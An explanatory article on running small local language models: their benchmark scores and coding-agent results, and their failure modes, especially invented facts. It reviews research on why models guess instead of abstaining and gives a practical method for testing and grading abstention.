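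Scores from the same version can still be compared. On version 5.0.2, the median for comparable models is 11, so Qwen3.8-27B remains well ahead of most models its size. To compare models over time, Raschka used a separate measure, the Progress Index. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate based on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can place models that took different tests on one scale.

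Five of the index's 100 points depend on a low hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge. A model that declined every question on that test would get all five points, even if it could not answer any of them correctly. The index mostly measures capability, but a small difference between two models' scores could come from how readily they decline to answer.

The reasoning setting makes a larger difference. The scores and times in the next table come from Artificial Analysis's page on Qwen3.8-27B. Multiplying each time by the measured output speed gives the approximate number of tokens. The last column shows how long those tokens would take to generate on an RTX 3090, at the 42 tokens per second Bartlett measured for this model.

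| Reasoning level | Index score | Minutes per task, hosted | Tokens written per task | Minutes of writing on an RTX 3090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest (the default) | 20 | 28.8 | 111,000 | 44 |
| Medium | 18 | 23.3 | 88,000 | 35 |
| Low | 16 | 19.7 | 80,000 | 32 |
| Off | 10 | 13.3 | 45,000 | 18 |

With reasoning off, the model scores slightly below the median for its class. The low setting raises its score by six points. The highest setting adds another four but takes nine minutes per task on a hosted service. Comparable models take a median of 15.6 minutes, so even the low setting is slow.

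The times for the RTX 3090 are rough. They leave out the time to read the prompts, and generation slows as a conversation grows. Multi-token prediction would shorten these times. The tasks are far longer than a typical chatbot question, but close to what people ask of a coding agent.

### Coding agents and image tasks

A coding agent is a program that lets a model read files, edit them and run commands, step by step, until a task is done. Willison connected Qwen3.8-27B to an agent called Pi, which he chose because its standing instructions are short. He opened his own software project, Datasette, and asked the model how its login system worked. The model looked through several files and gave an answer he judged "very solid". He then asked for a program to turn the record of that session into a readable document, and the model wrote and tested one that worked correctly.

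The model also did well on image tasks. Willison gave it a photograph of two pelicans and three smaller birds and asked for the coordinates of the pelicans. The two boxes it returned fitted exactly. He then asked for a web page that would draw such boxes on any picture. The page worked at the first attempt with the highest level of reasoning, but the one made with reasoning off drew the boxes in the wrong places, although it looked finished.

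That result is a reason to leave reasoning on, but in Willison's other tests much of the reasoning was wasted. He did not think the better of his two pelican drawings was worth the 21-minute wait. When he asked for a drawing of a circle, the model spent several minutes planning colour schemes and moving parts, then produced an elaborate animation. It also used up LM Studio's default context of 8,192 tokens by reasoning about "even the most mundane of problems". He recommends starting with low reasoning or none, which fits the index scores reasonably well.

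Willison ran the model on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory and on a DGX Spark, not on a gaming card, and got about 15 to 30 tokens per second. He says speed is the only thing keeping him from using the model every day. Hosted models were much faster, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 184 tokens per second. On a 24 GB gaming card, the answers should be about as good and arrive faster than on his machines.

Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, wrote in June 2026 that he had been using Qwen3.6-27B almost every day for a month and a half, partly on an RTX 5090. He said the model handled "small mundane tasks" and called it helpful but "nothing really impressive" (quoted in Willison, 2026). His modest description is more credible because he has more reason than most to like local models.

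Raschka ran more systematic tests in *Using Local Coding Agents*, though with very few tasks. The first set measured how well models judged what to do next. Each model read a description of a programming problem and had to choose one action, such as opening a file, editing it or giving a final answer. The software checked the choice without carrying it out.

| Model | Correct choices out of 5 |
|---|---|
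| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3 |
| North Mini Code, from the Canadian company Cohere | 1 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0 |

Five tasks are too few to rank models that score 3 and 1, so the errors are more informative than the scores. In one task, a program had stopped working after someone reorganised its code, and the right first step was to read a file that contained the missing information. All three models could have opened it, but they asked the user for clarification instead. The task may have been ambiguous, since all three gave the same response. Either way, a model can sound uncertain by asking for help without having identified what it doesn't know.

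In Raschka's second set, the models worked on five coding problems inside complete agents, which carried out each action and returned the result. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and North Mini Code each solved four of the five in Alibaba's Qwen-Code and all five in Anthropic's Claude Code. Gemma 4 E2B failed most of the problems in Qwen-Code, and Raschka advises against using it as a coding agent except for very narrow tasks.

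The better results in the second set may be due to the agents. When a command fails, an agent gives the model the error message and lets it try again, so a model that often picks the wrong first step can still finish the job. However, the two sets contain different tasks, so comparing them does not show how much an agent helps.

The choice of agent affected token use more clearly than success. Raschka's *Local Open-Weight LLMs in Coding Harnesses*, which summarizes these tests, reports that Claude Code used about twice as many tokens as OpenAI's Codex. Most of the difference was in the text the model had to read. One Claude Code run involved about 578,000 tokens of input and only 4,500 of output over 25 steps, because the agent resent earlier messages and file contents at each step. At the 1,540 tokens per second that Bartlett measured for reading prompts on an RTX 3090 gaming card, reading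 all that input from scratch would take more than six minutes. Software that keeps the cache from the previous step can skip most of that reading.

Raschka's tests are limited evidence about gaming cards because they ran on a Mac and a DGX Spark, where the larger models used up to 30 GB of memory with long inputs. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is also slightly over the size limit for a small model. The tests checked only whether the code worked, not whether it was easy to read or maintain.

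### Loops and invented facts in business use

The least flattering account comes from Alex Ellis, who founded a small software business that relies on such a model and makes tools for running programs on servers. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026) reports that the company's graphics card paid for itself in two or three months and that the model continues to meet one specific business need. But Ellis still cannot trust it to work unsupervised, and uses Claude or Codex for most programming.

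Ellis says the model's worst trait is "the infinite loops and hallucination risk", and that both appear most when users compress a model to fit a consumer card. The business runs an RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card with 96 GB of memory, so it can use much lighter compression than a gaming card allows. If Ellis is right, someone with a 16 GB or 24 GB card should expect more of these problems than the business has had. This is one user's experience, not a controlled comparison.

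Ellis also disputes some enthusiasts' claim, based on benchmark scores, that local models are only about 12% behind. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test in which models fix real faults in software projects, Qwen3.6-27B scores 77.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 88.6%. The small model therefore fails on 22.8% of the problems and the large one on 11.4%, so the small model fails twice as often. Failure rates are the more useful comparison for someone who has to find and repair each failure.

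The test's content also matters. SWE-bench Verified uses problems from Python projects, where most code does one thing at a time, while Ellis's company writes Go programs that run many activities at once across several machines. Developers can also tune a model for such a well-known test. Ellis's complaint therefore supports Epoch AI's warning but does not measure the effect.

A model can get stuck in a loop because of how it was set up. *How I Run Local LLMs for Coding (and Why the Quant Matters)* describes a user running a 27-billion-parameter model as a coding assistant on a 24 GB RTX 3090 Ti. The model repeated itself because one setting was missing from the sampler, the part of the software that picks each token from the model's probabilities. Once a passage has appeared twice, the most likely continuation is often a third copy, and some sampler settings counteract this. The user also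 found that one type of quantization silently corrupted the output. If a new installation produces loops, the sampler settings and the quantization are worth checking before attributing the problem to the model.

Similar complaints appear in the Hacker News discussion *Has anyone replaced Claude/GPT with a local model for daily coding?*. One user of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reports that the model frequently gets stuck in loops and surprisingly often makes mistakes in the command for editing a file. It then rereads the files at length instead of correcting the command. When a request leaves something open, the model takes the easiest route, which is often poor design. The user compares it to a junior colleague who needs close guidance, but estimates that it still makes the work five times as fast, compared with fifteen times for Claude Opus. Those multiples are guesses, but the errors described match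 what Raschka and Ellis saw.

### Suitable tasks and signs of failure

Small models are best suited to short tasks whose results are easy to check. One example is converting a file from one format to another, because the user can run the program and look at the output. Another is finding where a codebase handles logins, because the user can open the files the model lists. Small models are also suited to marking objects in photographs, as long as someone checks the boxes the model draws.

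Local models also make sense for private material and for large volumes of routine work. Raschka would rather have a local model process receipts than send them to a provider. Ellis argues that open-weight models can be valuable in heavy, repeated use, where per-token charges add up quickly. Speed matters less for such jobs because they can run overnight. The user still needs a way to catch errors, such as checking that the items on each receipt sum to the total.

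Small models are poorly suited to long unsupervised projects because errors accumulate over many steps. If a model got each step right 98% of the time and never noticed its mistakes, it would complete a 50-step task without error only 36% of the time. Agents improve on this by returning error messages, but these appear only when something visibly breaks. Small models are also a poor choice for decisions that require judgement about a whole system. They store fewer facts than large models, so they are poorly suited to answering factual questions without a source to consult. The smallest models, such as Gemma 4 E2B, are unsuitable even for many ordinary coding tasks.

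Some failures are much easier to notice than others.

| Failure | What the user sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same text or action again and again | Ellis's loops |
| Reasoning that fills the context | A long wait and no answer | Willison's first attempts, with 8,192 tokens |
| A faulty command | An error message, or an agent that rereads files | The edit commands in the Hacker News discussion |
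| Unrequested work | A slow, elaborate result | Willison's animated circle |
| A plausible but wrong result | Something that looks finished | The web page that misplaced the boxes |
| An invented fact | An ordinary, confident answer | Ellis's hallucination risk |

The first four waste time but are easy to notice. Willison could tell the boxes were misplaced by looking at the pelicans. A user given an invented fact about tax law or a drug dose has nothing comparable to look at, and a user who could recognise it as false would probably not have needed to ask.

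## Why language models guess instead of saying "I don't know"

Invented facts are the hardest of these failures to notice. The best-known explanation for them is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers argue that training on text makes such errors likely even if every sentence in the text is true, and that the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing.

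### Errors from training on text

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but learning a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help it work out the next person's.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can serve as the sorter. The tester looks up the probability the model gives each statement and marks the statement valid if that probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. For any model:

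share of errors in its writing ≥ 2 × share of mistakes on the test − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. δ is a calibration gap, the difference between the share of the training text above the cut-off and the share of the model's output above it. Training on text keeps δ small, because a model with a large gap could fit the text better by scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down.

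The factor of 2 arises because false statements make up half of the test, so each one counts for 1/(2E) of the total. If the model gives a false statement a probability above 1/E, the sorter wrongly labels it true. This adds 1/(2E) to the sorter's error rate, but at least twice as much to the model's. The sorter also mislabels true statements that fall below the cut-off. If some of the training text falls there, a calibrated model must put about the same share of its own output there, and nearly all of that output will be false because false statements far outnumber true ones.

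Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is only 1/364. For birthdays that never appeared in the training text, the sorter can do little better than chance and gets about half the test wrong. The lower limit on errors therefore approaches 100%.

The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many are missing from it. An old estimate of Alan Turing's implies that if 20% of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text will be new. A base model trained on that sample should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

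A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would poorly match its training text, which mostly makes claims. Adding some "I don't know" replies to that text does not eliminate the guessing.

This limit depends on the training text, not on the model's size. Kalai and colleagues treat errors from an inadequate model separately. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and found one. If a small model cannot store a fact it has read many times, the resulting errors presumably belong in this category too, so such a model should make more errors than the share of facts appearing only once in the text suggests.

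### Grading that rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, so guessing always has a higher expected score than declining.

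Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined work this way, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. The exception, WildBench, uses another model to score replies out of ten. Under its instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a helpful answer containing factual errors.

A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), shows how much this can distort a comparison. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, once without further instructions and once with an instruction never to abstain.

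| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Never abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Never abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without instructions to guess, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, despite making almost four times as many errors. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini has higher accuracy. GPT-5-mini also chose fairly well which questions to decline. It was right on 43% of the questions it answered freely, but on only about 9% of the extra ones it answered when told to guess.

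### A scoring rule with a threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose a rule that makes abstaining worthwhile. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence threshold. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is the better choice when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides gives p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t.

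At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, which would put the break-even point at 67%.) If a model is 20% sure, the expected score for answering is 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, so it should abstain. If it is 80% sure, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Ordinary accuracy scoring is the case t = 0, where the expected scores are 0.2 and 0.8 points and the model should answer both times.

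An equivalent scoring rule gives t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, the unsure model gets 0.75 points if it abstains and an expected 0.2 points if it guesses.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some school examinations do it. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the scoring rule and that the main benchmarks should adopt it, since developers can ignore a separate test for hallucination.

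The 2026 paper tested this on four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this precaution lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the same precaution raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models showed the same pattern.

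But stating the rule did not make the models careful enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the precaution, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that small open models respond even less to the threshold.

### Whether smaller models are more overconfident

A smaller model has learned fewer facts, but it could still recognize which questions it can't answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know", while a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The example shows that a small model can be well calibrated, but it isn't evidence that existing small models are.

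Researchers commonly hold that calibration improves with size and that smaller models are more overconfident. *Second Guess* (2026) cites several papers for this view. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested it by running compressed versions of eleven models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on a laptop. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and stated its confidence as a number.

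The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets of questions. On school science questions, Qwen2.5-0.5B got 34% right and Qwen2.5-14B got 92%. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.50 for the smaller model and 0.02 for the larger one. The larger model was better calibrated because it answered more questions correctly, not because it expressed more doubt.

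*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares models before and after post-training. It measures confidence by the probabilities the models give to the answer letters on multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Calibration error, base version | Calibration error, post-trained, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 |
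| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Size makes little consistent difference among the base versions, but after post-training the smaller model is worse in all three families. So small size alone does not seem to cause overconfidence. Shen's explanation may apply here too. If post-training pushes every model towards certainty, the less accurate model ends up with the larger gap between confidence and accuracy.

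The best evidence against a size effect concerns a different property, whether a model gives its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) measured this in five models, from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than chance.

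With P(True) as the confidence measure, Ministral scored 67% on general academic questions and GPT-4.1 scored 62%, although GPT-4.1 answered far more of them correctly. On medical questions, Ministral scored 65% and GPT-4.1 scored 64%. GPT-4.1 did better on questions built around common misconceptions, scoring 71% to Ministral's 57%. Across all five models and nine confidence measures, the researchers found no steady trend with model size.

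Shen's results for stated confidence are less encouraging, with an AUROC close to 50% in models below 2 billion parameters and only about 65% in the best larger ones. The studies used different signals, and a number a model writes out may carry less information than the probabilities behind it.

On balance, smaller models seem more overconfident after post-training, but those of 3 billion parameters or more can still rank their answers by likelihood of being correct about as well as much larger ones. This ranking matters more for abstention than overconfidence does, because a user can correct inflated confidence by measuring it on questions with known answers and raising the threshold for answering, but this does not fix a poor ranking.

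### How preference training sharpens probabilities

A base model that never saw a person's birthday in its training data may still write a wrong date, but it spreads its probability over many dates, so its confidence in that date is low. Post-training can remove this sign that the date may be wrong.

It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Preference training comes next. The developer collects pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and adjusts the model to favour the better one. In a common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), training tries to reduce this quantity for each pair:

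loss = −ln σ(β × m)

The margin, m, measures how much more strongly the model favours the better reply than it did before preference training. β is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Widening the margin always lowers the loss, but by less and less. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out that the method rewards relative preference whether or not the resulting probabilities are realistic. Training still widens the margin when the model lacks the relevant fact.

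Suppose a model answers many two-option questions, assigns 60% probability to its top option each time, and is right 60% of the time. It is well calibrated. If training then cubes the odds, from 1.5:1 to about 3.4:1, the model's confidence rises to 77%, but its accuracy stays at 60% because its top option is the same.

Moon found almost exactly this pattern in four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers had published each training stage. Overconfidence, the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy, rose by 0.093 on 500 multiple-choice questions between supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Accuracy fell by only 0.005, which could be chance. Rescaling the probabilities with a single number per model removed nearly all the difference in calibration, and the AUROC hardly changed. The four models have related training recipes, so their results are not independent.

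Overconfidence after post-training looks worse in free-form answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, before and after all post-training. The base versions made between 38 and 104 errors with at least 95% confidence. The post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 percentage points, so post-training did more than sharpen the models' existing preferences among answers.

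Part of the increase came from the chat format. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the weights, but their counts don't support that for every model. When they gave the post-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models, about half of the increase remained in Mistral-7B, a third in Qwen3-8B and only a seventh in Llama 3 8B. On multiple-choice questions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the format mattered much less. Post-training added 0.13 to the average calibration error, and the chat format added another 0.03. They also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when the user supplied it.

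Huang and colleagues tested the cause more directly by capping the DPO margin while training Mistral-7B. After eight passes through the data, the capped version made 35% fewer high-confidence errors than the uncapped one. The difference was only 2% after a single pass, so unlimited margins probably matter most when training is long.

### Objections to the incentive account

Evaluations may encourage guessing even though, as OpenAI concedes, they "do not directly cause hallucinations". Developers use scores to choose between training methods and model versions, so they tend to keep whatever scores well. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that calibration suffers because developers do not measure it. This explanation is plausible but hard for outsiders to check. Preference training could also cause guessing, even without benchmarks. If it is the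 main cause, new scoring rules will help only if they lead developers to change their training.

The 2025 paper's claim that models are always in "test-taking" mode is too strong. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA questions without any special instruction. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the option to abstain without stating a threshold, and it abstained more often when its confidence was lower. Its confidence predicted whether it abstained far better than question difficulty did. These results show that current grading does not force every model to guess, but both models are hosted, so the results are not evidence about small ones.

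Kalai and colleagues dispute some critics' view that search tools will solve the problem, because a search can fail, and ordinary grading still rewards a guess when it does. Hallucination is not inevitable, although others say it is. The mathematical limit applies only to models that stay calibrated to their training text, and a simple program that looks up stored answers and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

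Kalai and colleagues accept two further criticisms. People rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test that states one is unlike ordinary use. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained also leaves out useful answers in between. For example, a model that can't give the date of Kalai's birthday might still be able to answer that it is in autumn.

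## How to test whether a model admits uncertainty

Testing how a local model handles questions it can't answer takes one graphics card, about 400 questions and a few evenings. The tester asks the model the questions under three prompts, has a second model grade the replies, and checks a sample of the grades by hand. Most of the time is spent writing questions and checking grades.

### The questions

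A model can do well on one kind of question and badly on another, so the test set needs several groups of questions. These group sizes are a workable minimum.

| Group | Number | Example | Good reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 100 | What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra |
| Rare facts | 100 | Who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy? | Carl Ginet, or "I don't know" |
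| No answer | 50 | What is the delivery date in this contract? (It gives none.) | The contract doesn't give one |
| False premise | 50 | In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? | He won only one |
| Answerable twins of the last two groups | 100 | In which year did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize? | 1911 |

Public question sets can supply the first two groups. PopQA ranks its questions by the popularity of their subject, so a tester can take common facts from the top and rare ones from the bottom. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned selection of 1,000 rare-fact questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA, which contained some wrong reference answers. SimpleQA Verified is too hard to use alone. When Moon tried 200 of its questions on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, they got only 6% to 11% right. A model that declined every question would look almost ideal, because it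 would lose so few right answers.

Questions the tester writes should have one short answer. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe how they revised their questions for a test by Artificial Analysis. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many answers, so they specified a Privy Council case decided in 2020. A careful model might respond to the original question by asking which case the user means. A grader would then record an abstention, which wouldn't show whether the model knew the answer.

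A false premise should contain a checkable error and sound natural. For example, *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) asks models to discuss the controversy when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2019, although the model came out in 2023. The prompt should not hint that something is wrong. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter model Minerva went wrong on 29 of 125 false-premise prompts, far fewer than in an earlier test of the same model. The paper attributes the drop to the new prompts, which all ended by asking for the disputed fact and so invited a correction.

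The twins show whether a model recognizes the problem or just declines questions of that type. For the contract, the twin is the same question about a copy that includes the date. Twins should be easy to answer, so that declining one is clearly a mistake. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a test of geographical reasoning, shows why an ordinary question is a poor substitute. Some of its answerable questions were built from the same templates as its false-premise questions. Without a search tool, every model refused these more often than it refused answerable questions overall, by 7 to 48 percentage points.

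### Settings and prompts

The tester should run the exact model file that will be used daily, since compression can change both the model's accuracy and how often it declines to answer. The reasoning setting, system prompt and software version should also match those in daily use. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, for example, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the version of Apple's on-device model that app developers can use, rather than the specialised version behind Apple's published results. Each question should start a new conversation. Turning off random sampling (temperature 0) makes a run easier to repeat.

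The first prompt is the question alone, which shows what the model does by default. The second adds a line that Moon used: "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'." The third, also from Moon, tells the model to make its best guess and never abstain. This third prompt shows what the model could have answered, and only the common and rare facts need it.

That makes 1,000 replies. An RTX 3090 running a 27-billion-parameter model at 44 tokens per second needs about 19 minutes to write them if each is 50 tokens long. If the model also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning for each reply, the test takes almost 13 hours.

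The token limit must leave room for the reasoning, and the tester should count cut-off replies separately. In Moon's results, 99% of the replies from an unfinished training version of SmolLM3 3B hit the limit of 256 tokens, and the grader counted many of these fragments as abstentions, so the version's score is unreliable. It scored better than a program that always abstains, while all three later versions scored worse.

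### Grading the replies

Each reply is graded as right, wrong or abstained. On a false-premise question, "right" means the reply points out the error, and "wrong" means it goes along with it. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) includes a grading prompt for this that gives the grading model the false assumption and the correct information, so it doesn't have to find the error itself.

Hedged replies are the hardest to grade. A model might say it doesn't know who proposed the fake barns experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Jackson and colleagues count this reply as not attempted, although it includes the right name. The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) counts any attempt as an answer, "even random guesses". *Cortex* (2026) counts replies too vague to make a factual claim as abstentions, and *MARO* (2026), which tests question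 answering over Korean policy reports, puts hedges in a separate category. Two published abstention rates may therefore differ only because the papers grade hedges differently.

A reasonable rule is to count a reply as an answer if it settles on one candidate, even if it expresses doubt, and as an abstention if it names none or several. The tester should also mark the hedged replies and calculate the results twice, counting them once as answers and once as abstentions.

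Few people will want to grade 1,000 replies by hand. The simplest alternative is a keyword rule. Moon's rule checked the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know", "not sure" or "unable to answer". If it found none, it searched the reply for the correct answer. Another option is a grading model that reads the question, the reference answer and the reply. Moon compared both methods with hand labels assigned without knowing which model had written each reply. A Claude model labelled the same replies separately, and Moon settled the few disagreements.

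| Grader | Agreement on 240 random replies | Agreement on 60 disputed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97.1% | 86.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 83.3% |
| Keyword rule | 83.8% | 10.0% |

The disputed replies are those that Qwen3-30B-A3B and the keyword rule classified differently. The keyword rule was nearly always wrong on these, often because a small model had failed to answer but used none of the listed phrases. The released version of SmolLM3 abstained on 10% of questions according to Qwen3-30B-A3B and on 0.1% according to the keyword rule. For OLMo 3 7B, switching between the two methods changed the threshold score by 0.27, more than the size of the score itself (−0.23).

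Keyword matching works when the prompt dictates the words. When Moon told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the two methods disagreed about abstention on 0.4% of replies. But that instruction also changes how often models abstain, so a test that uses it can't show how often they abstain without it. Pandey and colleagues graded by pattern matching and found that Apple's model gave confident answers to 69% of false-premise questions. That figure may be somewhat too high if the model corrected some premises in words that the patterns missed.

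Using a grading model is practical on one card, because the tester can save the replies, unload the model under test and then load the grader. If gpt-oss-20b is the model under test, a different model should grade its replies.

Grading models can also mislabel replies as abstentions. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with a human on 84 of 100 replies to unanswerable questions, and 10 of the 16 disagreements were false abstentions. In MARO, the grading model's abstention labels matched the human labels in only 45 of 80 cases. Grading short factual answers seems easier. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), two strong grading models agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 replies, though both could have made the same mistakes.

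The grading prompt may contribute to the problem. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reproduces the prompt from AbstentionBench, a well-known test of abstention, which includes whether the tested model should have abstained on the question. Leaving this out is safer, since it could bias the verdict towards the expected one. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) more usefully adds a grade for cases where the grading model is unsure, and a tester can read those replies personally.

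A hand check of 100 random replies is enough to reveal a bad grader. The tester should label them before looking at the grades. It also helps to read 50 replies on which the grading model and a keyword rule disagree, because mistakes are concentrated there. Qwen3-30B-A3B was wrong on about 3% of Moon's random replies but 13% of the disputed ones. Only the random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate. If the grading model is wrong on more than about 5% of the random replies, its prompt needs work. After three rounds of checking and correction, the grading model in *AgentAbstain* (2026) disagreed with the human majority on 4 of 200 replies. It labeled all four as abstentions, and the humans did not.

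### The measures, worked for three models

R, W and D are the numbers of questions a model answers correctly, answers incorrectly and declines to answer, and N is their total. Suppose three hypothetical models are asked about the 200 common and rare facts. Model A answers every question, model B answers 60, and model C always replies "I don't know".

| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
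| Right / wrong / declined | R / W / D | 90 / 110 / 0 | 48 / 12 / 140 | 0 / 0 / 200 |
| Accuracy | R ÷ N | 45% | 24% | 0% |
| Coverage | (R + W) ÷ N | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Accuracy when answering | R ÷ (R + W) | 45% | 80% | undefined |
| Hallucination rate | W ÷ (W + D) | 100% | 8% | 0% |
| Right-minus-wrong index | 100 × (R − W) ÷ N | −10 | +18 | 0 |
| Threshold score, t = 0.75 | (R − 3W) ÷ N | −1.2 | +0.06 | 0 |

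The threshold score deducts 3 points for each wrong answer, the penalty Kalai and colleagues proposed for t = 0.75. The right-minus-wrong index is the same score at t = 0.5, multiplied by 100. Jackson and colleagues use this index and the hallucination rate, and add a grade for partly correct answers.

Model C has the best hallucination rate but is useless, because it abstains on every question and a one-line program could do the same. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, so it doesn't penalize C for never being right. The index and the threshold score rank C below B but still above A. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always abstained would have come fourth of the 36 they tested, because only three scored above zero.

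Accuracy when answering is just as easy to inflate. A model that answered one easy question correctly and declined the other 199 would score 100%. Both measures should therefore be reported with coverage, the share of questions the model answered.

The forced run shows whether B declined the questions it was more likely to get wrong, which none of these numbers can show. Suppose B, when forced, gets 90 of the 200 questions right, including 48 of the 60 it had chosen to answer. It then gets 42 of the 140 declined questions right, or 30%, compared with 80% of the questions it chose to answer. By declining, B avoided 98 wrong answers but lost 42 right ones. If it had declined at random, both percentages would be close to 45%. The comparison should use the forced answers for both groups, because a model may change its answer when the prompt changes.

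### Sampling error

Another 60 questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different result. For a share p measured on n answers, the usual 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For B, this is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 60), or about 10 percentage points, so its true accuracy when answering could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. At 75%, its threshold score would be zero, so B's score of +0.06 doesn't prove that it does better than C. Halving the margin to 5 points would take about 250 answers, which at B's coverage means more than 800 questions.

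Results for the smaller groups of questions are less precise. With 50 false-premise questions and a result near 50%, the margin of error is 14 points. Pandey and colleagues used 110 questions, and their result of 69% has a range of 60% to 77%. A test of this size can distinguish a model that usually catches false premises from one that rarely does, but it can't rank two similar models.

### Wording effects and leaked questions

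An abstention rate depends on both the model and the prompt. Moon gave twelve versions of small models the same questions with different added instructions. All but the last of these instructions included a threshold of 0.75.

| Instruction | Average abstention rate |
|---|---|
| The rule, plus a request for a reply of a few words | 9% |
| "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure", otherwise abstain | 10% |
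| The original rule | 20% |
| The rule as a penalty of 3 points | 24% |
| Reply "I don't know" if the probability is below 75% | 35% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |

Two instructions with nearly the same meaning gave results of 10% and 35%, so the tester should repeat the second run with the permission worded differently and report both results.

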